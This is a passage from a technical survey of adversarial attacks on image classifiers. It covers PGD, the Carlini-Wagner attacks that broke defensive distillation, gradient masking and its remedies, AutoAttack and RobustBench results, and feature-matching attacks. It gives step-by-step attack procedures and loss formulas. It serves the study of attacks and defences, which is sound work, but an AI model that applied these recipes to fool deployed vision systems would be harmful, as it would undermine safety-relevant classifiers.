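|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
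| Repeated steps away from the correct label | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Allowing a larger perturbation barely helped the one-step attack, while the repeated attack aimed at the least likely label left the network with almost no correct answers. Any wrong label counts as a success in these figures, so they do not show how often the network gave the least likely label.

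Aiming at a target label worked better here than pushing away from the correct one, even when any error counted as success. One possible reason is that when the network gives the correct label a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of that label's loss is close to zero at every logit, and numerical rounding can erase it. The gradient of the loss for an improbable label has an entry close to −1 at that label's logit, so the attack still has a clear direction.

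### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats the repeated attack as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimization method. Projection replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this is the same as clipping each value, so Akhtar and Mian describe the basic iterative method as equivalent to PGD. Mądry and colleagues also start the attack from a random point within the budget instead of from the clean picture.

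For a chosen label t, the attack runs as follows:

1. Choose the budget ε, the step size α and the number of steps.
2. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of x, and clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of loss(x′, t) with respect to the current picture x′.
4. Subtract α · sign(gradient) from x′.
5. Project: move any value more than ε from its original back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.
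6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
7. Check whether the network labels the result t. If it does not, start again from another random point.

For an untargeted attack, the attacker uses the correct label y in step 3, adds in step 4 instead of subtracting, and accepts any wrong label in step 7.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and the random start moves it to 125. If raising the value lowers the loss for t, the first step raises it to 127. The second step raises it to 129, and projection brings it back to 128. If the gradient for this pixel later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value to 126.

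A network's loss can have many separate peaks within the budget, so a single run might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this for the untargeted attack by starting it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their final losses were all similar. The researchers conjecture that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find a much higher loss. The experiment cannot rule out a narrow, isolated peak that gradients do not lead to.

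In a 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, repetition still raised the success rate against the ImageNet network ResNet-50. With ε = 16/255, the rate was 49.2% for FGSM and 99.6% for ten repeated steps without a random start. When they tried the same pictures on twelve other networks and defences, FGSM did better. The average success rates over those twelve work out at 28.7% for FGSM and 21.7% for the repeated attack.

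### Printed pictures and objects

The fine adjustments that repeated steps make are also fragile. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3. For FGSM with ε = 16, accuracy was 36% both before and after this process. For the least-likely-class attack, accuracy rose from 1% to 60%, so printing and photographing the pictures undid most of the attack. Each figure comes from about 100 pictures.

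In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made the attack survive such changes by including them in the objective. At each step they draw random viewpoints, distances, lighting levels, camera noise and printing errors, compute how these would alter the image the classifier receives, and lower the average loss for the target. A second term keeps the visible change small. They call the method expectation over transformation because it optimizes an expected value, or average, over random transformations of the input. In their main demonstration, they optimized the surface colours of a model turtle for a randomly chosen target, "rifle", and had it 3D-printed in colour. Inception v3 labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from many viewpoints, gave another wrong label in 16 and gave a correct label in 2. It labelled an unaltered print of the turtle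 correctly every time. A baseball with "espresso" as its target was labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

### Adversarial training

Because FGSM takes little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every step of training. Half of their training loss came from ordinary digits and half from FGSM versions computed against the current weights. The maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the perturbations.

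Testing a network only with the attack used in training can make it look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on one-step adversarial examples. Its accuracy against one-step attacks with ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to its 77.6% on clean images. Against repeated steps towards the least likely label, its accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a normally trained network.

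Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples could classify them more accurately than clean images. FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They call this "label leaking" and recommend against testing with single-step attacks that use the correct label.

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as a single problem. With θ for the network's weights:

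minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximise over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: loss_θ(x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the worst perturbation for each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those worst cases. In practice, PGD alters every picture in a batch, an ordinary training step on the altered pictures updates the weights, and the attack starts again against the new weights. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation is the right one for the outer problem if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

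The table shows the accuracy of the resulting networks. The strongest attack tested was PGD, with 100 steps and 20 random starts for MNIST and 20 steps for CIFAR-10.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest attack on the network itself | 89.3% | 45.8% |

For comparison, FGSM cut a normally trained MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The CIFAR-10 result was a large improvement at the time, and later networks have done much better. But the CIFAR-10 network was about 8 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than a normally trained network of the wider type, which scored 95.2%.

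The networks also had to be large. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, they ended up giving every picture the same label, although the same networks learned the ordinary task well. Training against FGSM at a large ε again gave no resistance to PGD.

The results apply only to the stated budget, and the MNIST network's accuracy drops sharply soon after ε passes 0.3. With ε above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. Mądry and colleagues use this to question an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which was measured only against FGSM.

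### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear models, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suspected extreme non-linearity. Engineers choose units such as ReLU and maxout partly because they are nearly linear and so easy to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the range where the sigmoid is almost straight. If the loss is close to linear, the earlier calculation applies, and many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the loss.

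Several of their results fit this hypothesis. FGSM assumes a linear loss and works on many kinds of network. When they gradually enlarged the perturbation of one digit, the logits of a maxout network changed along nearly straight line segments. They also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear classifier that gives high scores only near stored reference points. It misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. They mostly failed to build deeper RBF networks, because the ones that resisted attack were hard to train.

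The hypothesis may also explain why adversarial examples transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights will line up with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two other classifiers on digits altered to fool a maxout network. In cases where both the maxout network and the other classifier were wrong, the linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The linear classifier's higher agreement supports the hypothesis. But random choice among nine wrong labels would give only 11%, so even the RBF network agreed far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues take this to mean that the RBF network is partly linear too. It could equally mean that the networks share something other than linearity,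 and later work on relabelled training sets suggests that many networks learn the same fragile patterns in the data.

Repeated attacks succeed in ways that count against a strong version of the linearity hypothesis. If the loss were exactly linear throughout the budget, FGSM would find the best perturbation and further steps would add nothing. But on Inception v3 with ε = 16, repeated steps towards the least likely label cut accuracy to 0.7%, compared with 29.5% for a single step. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the clean picture, and the match with the gradient grew worse as the perturbations grew larger. They report that for small ε, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to give similar results. So the loss is closer to linear in the immediate surroundings of a picture than across a typical budget. These tests all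 concern the path from pixels to label. Sabour and colleagues later tested the hypothesis on hidden layers.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the linear argument. The change in score that a perturbation causes grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score w · x. If both grow at the same rate, a larger picture is no easier to attack. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, adding a little noise, and training a linear SVM to separate 3s from 7s at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool them on 99% of the test digits, the perturbations needed an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these norms are 0.16 and 0.155, so the perturbation needed per pixel was almost the same even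 though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

The objection depends on how the weights relate to the pictures. Enlarging a digit leaves each weight lined up with the same part of the digit, so the score and the shift grow together. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the pixel values, the contributions to w · x would largely cancel, and the score would grow only with the square root of the number of pixels. The shift would then outgrow the score, and Goodfellow and colleagues' argument depends on this.

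Tanay and Griffin also describe a linear classification problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would find that picture ambiguous too. A linear classifier for 10,000-pixel images therefore doesn't necessarily have adversarial examples.

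One explanation for adversarial examples is that the decision boundary is tilted. Natural pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can give a low-variance direction a large weight, which tilts the boundary, without making more mistakes on natural pictures. An attacker can then change the classifier's output by moving a picture slightly in that direction.

Suppose each picture has just two values, x₁ and x₂, and the classes lie around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with almost no variation in x₂. A classifier with the score x₁ separates them, and an attacker has to move (1, 0) by a distance of 1 to change its label. A classifier with the score x₁ + 100x₂ gives the same labels as long as x₂ stays very close to zero. But its boundary is almost parallel to the line through the centers of the two classes, so lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.01 changes the label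 of (1, 0).

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In one of their calculations, the variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Increasing the boundary's tilt towards the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

They attribute strong tilting to overfitting, and tested this by replacing 5% of the pictures in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. An SVM with suitable regularization (a penalty that discourages a close fit to every training picture) tilted by 3% of a right angle. Without regularization, the SVM fitted every noise picture and tilted by 97% of a right angle. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled this second SVM, much like those that fool GoogLeNet, even though it was a linear classifier.

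This explains how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile, but the evidence comes from linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesize that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of the same overfitting, and they say they don't know how to regularize them to prevent it. Good accuracy on new pictures doesn't rule out tilting. When they rescaled each MNIST pixel before training, the SVM's test error fell to 1.2%, but its tilt rose to 95% of a right angle.

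*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. An attacker would then have to change the picture in ways that natural pictures also vary, which would fit the observation that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stay closer to real images.

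## The Carlini and Wagner attack on defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a method of training classifiers. When it was published in 2015, it seemed to stop nearly every attack. Carlini and Wagner broke it a year later with a new label-targeted attack. The distilled networks still had adversarial examples close to almost every picture, but their gradients had become too small for the older attacks to use.

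### Training with a temperature

Engineers originally used distillation to copy a large network into a smaller one. The small network learns from the large network's probabilities instead of the plain labels. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", so the small network also learns that the two digits can look alike.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used two networks of the same size, because they wanted resistance to attack and not compression. They also divided the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

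p_i = exp(Z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(Z_j / T)

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. For the dog photograph, the probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% become 35.0%, 33.3% and 31.7% at T = 20.

The training has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives each training picture at that temperature.
3. Train a second network on these probabilities, still at the high temperature.
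4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

For fixed logits, raising T makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. Papernot and colleagues argued that the second network's weights would preserve this lower sensitivity after T returned to 1, although they said the argument needed further formal analysis.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 100 images from each of two standard datasets, trying to make the classifier assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes. The attack could change at most 112 input values. The table shows how often it produced the chosen label.

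| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than 1.4 percentage points, but the gradients almost disappeared. Without distillation, 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures had an average gradient size below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 7,908 after distillation at temperature T = 100. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become smoother.

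### Where the gradient went

Carlini and Wagner give a different explanation. During training, softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns to produce logits about T times larger. They found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. When the temperature returns to 1, softmax no longer scales these large logits down.

Suppose distillation turns the dog photograph's logits into 200, 100 and 0. At T = 100 the probabilities are the same as before. At T = 1 the probability of "cat" is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and that of "aeroplane" is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the aeroplane probability as 0 and the dog probability as 1. The gradient of the "dog" loss is then practically zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow.

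In exact arithmetic, an attacker aiming at "aeroplane" would still have a useful gradient. But if the attack's code rounds the probability to zero before taking its logarithm, that gradient is lost too. Carlini and Wagner found that this stopped the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues.

Dividing the distilled network's logits by T = 100 does not change its labels, so the boundaries between classes do not move. An attacker can therefore divide the logits by T before computing the loss. Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS then works again, but FGSM still fails, and they could not explain why.

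### Changing a few pixels towards a chosen label

Papernot and colleagues tested the defense with their own Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). It changes a few pixels by a large amount instead of all of them by a little, so it suits an L0 budget.

The attacker first computes how fast each class's output changes with each pixel. The table of all these rates is the Jacobian. A pixel is useful if raising it raises the output for the target t and lowers the total for the other classes. Its score in the saliency map is the product of the two effects:

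S_i = (∂F_t/∂x_i) × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

The score is zero if the target's output falls or the other classes' total rises. Few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack considers pixels in pairs. In Papernot and colleagues' example, raising the first pixel changes the target's output at a rate of 5 and the other classes' total at a rate of 0.1, so it narrowly fails. The second pixel has rates of −0.5 and −6, so it fails too. The pair's combined rates are 4.5 and −5.9, so it passes with a score of 26.55.

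The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full intensity, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the network outputs the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. On an MNIST network, it produced the target label 97.10% of the time, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

The outputs F can be probabilities or logits. Probabilities sum to 1, so the other classes together lose exactly what the target gains, and pairs therefore matter only with logits. Papernot and colleagues used probabilities against the distilled network, and the rounding described above removed their gradients.

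Using logits avoids the rounding, but the attack still fails because the saliency map gives every logit equal importance. If raising a pixel adds 10 to the target's logit and 15 to that of a very unlikely class, the attack skips the pixel, even though the model would still be far from predicting the unlikely class. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation makes this worse by enlarging all the logits.

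### Estimating the distance to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to measure how far a picture is from any wrong label, so their attack has no chosen target. It starts from a linear classifier with two classes and a score f(x) = w · x + b, whose sign gives the label. The shortest way to the boundary is straight along w:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

With w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 2, the perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32), which has a length of 0.4.

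With more than two classes, a boundary separates the current label from each alternative. The distance to each boundary is roughly the gap between the two logits divided by the length of that gap's gradient. In the dog photograph, the "cat" logit is 1 below the "dog" logit, and the "aeroplane" logit is 2 below it. If the gradients of these gaps have lengths 2 and 8, the distances are 0.5 and 0.25. DeepFool therefore moves towards "aeroplane", even though "cat" has the higher logit.

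A deep network's boundaries are curved, so the attack treats the network as linear around the current picture, moves to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats from there. At the end, it enlarges the perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary. Because the attack is greedy, it may not find the smallest perturbation.

On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, and L-BFGS's averaged 2.4%. L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. On GoogLeNet, the average perturbation was 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. The GoogLeNet comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM limits the L∞ norm rather than the L2 norm, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for the whole set, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images.

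### The L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner return to Szegedy and colleagues' problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label. They minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the network is from giving the target label t. Their main change is to compute f from the logits:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the classes other than the target. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives how far the target's logit is below that maximum. The table shows the loss for the target "aeroplane" at four stages of a possible attack on the dog photograph.

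| Logits for dog, cat, aeroplane | Margin | Loss with κ = 0 | Loss with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2, 1.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.8, 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 2 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |

In the second row the label is already "cat", but the loss is still positive because the target is "aeroplane". In the third row "aeroplane" leads, so with κ = 0 the loss is at its minimum and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. With κ = 1 the attack continues until "aeroplane" leads by 1.

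At the clean photograph, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is +1 for dog, 0 for cat and −1 for aeroplane. It is the same for the distilled network's logits of 200, 100 and 0, so it does not round to zero.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. With the change of variable described below, attacks using a loss built from the gap between two softmax probabilities reached a randomly chosen label only 44% of the time. Attacks using cross-entropy or the margin loss always reached it, but cross-entropy produced more distortion on average (4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss).

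A loss based on probabilities also makes c hard to choose. Near the clean picture, the target's probability hardly changes, so c has to be very large for the attack to start changing the picture. Closer to the boundary, the probability changes quickly, and the same c outweighs the term that keeps the perturbation small. For a loss that penalised target probabilities below 0.5, the average c was about a million. The target's logit changes almost linearly along the way, so one value of c can work throughout with the margin loss.

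### Keeping the pixels in range

Every altered pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Instead of searching over δ, Carlini and Wagner search over a new variable w, with

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 2 gives 0.98 and w = −2 gives 0.02. The attacker can then use Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts its step sizes and carries over some movement from earlier steps. Clipping after each step can interfere with that movement.

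The tanh change of variables matters less than the choice of loss. With the margin loss and random targets, clipping after every step gave an average distortion of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 obtained with tanh.

### Choosing c and κ

Here c multiplies the loss, so the attacker looks for the smallest c that works. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations grew. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to narrow the range, running a full optimization for each value. For 70% of pictures, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best one found, and for 98% the distance was within 30%.

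The constant κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed every other logit. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 for the smallest perturbations and raise it when the image must also fool a second network. They trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and found that the transfer rate between them rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% at κ = 40. This second way of breaking distillation required no gradients from the distilled network.

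### The L0 and L∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 version uses the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it estimates how much each pixel's change lowered the loss, restores the least useful pixel to its original value and fixes it there. It stops when the remaining pixels can no longer produce the target label. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds more.

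The L∞ norm is hard to minimise by gradient descent. If two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499, its gradient pushes down the first and ignores the second, which may then become the largest, and the optimizer can go back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(δ_i − τ, 0)

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below it, the attack reduces it by a tenth and continues. (As printed, the formula penalises only increases, although an L∞ budget also limits decreases.)

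### Results on ordinary and distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 test pictures from each set and tried three kinds of target: the wrong label that needed the smallest change, a random wrong label, and the wrong label that needed the largest change. Their attacks reached the target every time, on both ordinary and distilled networks. The table gives the average distance on the ordinary network, then on one distilled at T = 100.

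| Test set and norm | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 8.5 → 10 | 16 → 19 | 33 → 36 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 → 1.7 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 2.60 → 2.9 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 5.9 → 7.4 | 13 → 15 | 24 → 29 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 → 0.002 | 0.013 → 0.023 | 0.019 → 0.038 |

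(The 0.002 is probably a misprint, since the other distances in that row rose.)

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. This is a fair summary for MNIST. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 there had no effect on the average distance, although the success rate of JSMA fell just as Papernot and colleagues had reported. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distances nearly doubled but were still very small. An L2 norm of 0.60 spread over 3,072 values corresponds to a typical change of about 3 grey levels per value.

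None of the earlier attacks found adversarial examples on the distilled networks. They worked on ordinary networks, but usually less well than the new attacks. JSMA had to change at least 45 pixels to reach a random MNIST label, compared with 16 for the new L0 attack. DeepFool's average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.85, compared with 0.17 for the new L2 attack when it targeted the easiest label. FGSM reached a random label 42% of the time on MNIST and never reached the hardest one.

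Repeated gradient-sign steps came closest to matching the Carlini and Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, they reached a randomly chosen target label every time, with an average L∞ distance of 0.014, compared with 0.013 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. They did slightly better for the easiest target label, with an average distance of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked Inception v3 on ImageNet. The average L2 distance from the original image was 0.96 for a random target label and 2.22 for the least likely one. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because comparing every pair of input values would take about 2³⁶ operations per step.

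### Gradient masking

Akhtar and Mian describe defensive distillation as an example of gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven also depended on hidden or misleading gradients. Attacks designed for each of these seven broke six completely and one partly.

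They found three causes, each with its own remedy.

Some defences include an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel value to the nearest tenth. The rounded value usually stays the same when the pixel changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. To get a useful gradient, the attacker runs the real operation on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For rounding, the approximation can simply return the picture unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

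Other defenses randomly transform the picture or the network, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. The attacker averages gradients over many random transformations, the method also used for the 3D-printed turtle.

The third kind of defense runs the picture through a long loop of calculations before classifying it, which makes the gradient vanish or explode in the backward pass. The attacker instead searches over a different variable, z, and builds the picture from z so that the loop leaves the picture unchanged. The backward pass can then skip the loop.

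Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than repeated ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training showed none of these signs. Under an L∞ budget of 0.031, their CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 47%, while the four broken defences tested under the same conditions kept between 0% and 9%. (For defences that also used adversarial training, the figures are for the defence alone.)

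### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and the people who propose a defence have little reason to try hard to break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks and needs no tuning. A network counts as robust on a picture only if all four attacks fail.

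Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with large steps, check progress at intervals, and halve the step and return to the best picture so far if the loss has stopped rising steadily. The first uses cross-entropy. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which for an untargeted attack is

DLR = −(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i) / (Z_first − Z_third)

where Z_first and Z_third are the highest and third-highest logits. For the dog photograph it equals −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. For the distilled logits of 200, 100 and 0 it is −100/200, which is also −0.5. The ordinary margin would change from −1 to −100. A defender therefore can't affect this loss by rescaling the logits.

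The choice of loss made more difference than the automatic steps. Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, the most successful fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Automatic steps lowered this to 54.00%, and also changing the loss to DLR lowered it to 48.53%.

The other two attacks are FAB, a white-box method, and Square Attack, a black-box method that can succeed where gradients are useless. Croce and Hein ran the whole set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 networks it was lower by more than 10%.

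AutoAttack's DLR attack and FAB each target nine wrong labels in turn, even though any error counts as a success. This takes longer, but it can find errors that an untargeted attack misses, because an untargeted attack on the margin follows whichever wrong class is currently closest. Suppose "cat" scores 1 below "dog" and "aeroplane" scores 2 below it, and that perturbations within the budget can raise "cat" by at most 0.8 relative to "dog" but can raise "aeroplane" by 2.5. The untargeted attack pushes towards "cat" and may stop with the label still "dog", while an attack targeting "aeroplane" can succeed.

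Nine targets cover every wrong label in CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of those in ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under attack. It measures this with AutoAttack, but accepts lower figures from attacks adapted to a particular defence. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026, for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

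| Network | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading network, published 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

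The leading network was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Its robust accuracy is almost 30 percentage points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network, but an attacker can still make it mislabel about a fifth of the test images it would otherwise label correctly.

MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network's hidden features. It would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but an attack using BPDA brought it down to second place. The stable neural ODE lost 7 points when the attacker computed the adversarial examples on the network it was built from and transferred them, one of the signs of gradient masking. (The k-winners-take-all test used a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255.)

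Extra targeted attacks have made much less difference. Several teams added one that tries multiple target labels, which lowered AutoAttack's figures by 0.01 to 0.13 points.

All these figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack may still lower them. One network on the list also has a proven lower limit of 32.24% on its robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduces that accuracy to 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

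## Images that copy another image's hidden representation

The attacks in the last three sections all target a label. In November 2015, Sabour and colleagues posted the feature-matching attack, which makes the hidden representation of one photograph, the source, resemble that of another, the guide. The two photographs need not look alike; in one example, the source is a car and the guide is a dog.

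The idea is older than its use on deep networks. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) mentions earlier work by Tatu and colleagues, who added noise to make any two images almost identical in SIFT space. SIFT, a hand-designed representation, describes small patches of an image by the directions of their edges.

### The objective and the solver

With x for the source and g for the guide, the attack solves this problem:

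minimise ‖φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(g)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Sabour and colleagues usually set the limit (δ in their notation, ε in most other papers) at 10 of the 255 grey levels. The same value worked for most layers, networks and images, and they raised it only for layers close to the input. The changes were barely visible, and they found no natural image for which a person could see the guide in the altered source.

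They use L-BFGS-B, the box-constrained optimizer that Szegedy and colleagues had used. It suits an L∞ budget because the budget gives each pixel value its own lower and upper limit.

Suppose a hidden layer has only two activations, which are (1, 4) for the source, a photograph of a dog, and (5, 1) for the guide, a picture of an aeroplane. The distance between the two representations is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the source's activations is twice the difference between them, or (−8, 6), so the attacker needs to raise the first activation and lower the second. Backpropagation converts this into a gradient for every pixel value. The difference shrinks to zero as the altered picture's representation approaches the guide's, and the attack is complete when the two match. A label attack with cross-entropy has no such end point, because its loss keeps falling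 as the target's logit rises.

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a faster version of the attack, included in a public library, that takes a fixed number of gradient steps instead of running L-BFGS-B. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses the same distance but lets the attacker target any list of activations, even one that doesn't come from an image.

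### How close the match is

Most of the experiments use CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Its input is an image of 154,587 colour values. Its last hidden layer, FC7, has 4,096 activations, and a single linear layer turns these into the 1,000 class scores.

Sabour and colleagues divide the distance between the altered picture and the guide by the original distance between the source and the guide. A ratio of 1 means the altered picture is no closer to the guide than the source was, and 0 means a perfect match. If the ratio is below 0.5, the altered picture is closer to the guide than to the source.

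At FC7 the average ratio was 0.32 with a limit of 5 grey levels, 0.12 with a limit of 10 and 0.05 with a limit of 25. In a test on more than 20,000 pairs with a limit of 5, the ratio fell below 0.8 for 99.9% of pairs. The altered picture was typically much closer to its guide than ordinary pictures of the guide's class were to their nearest neighbours.

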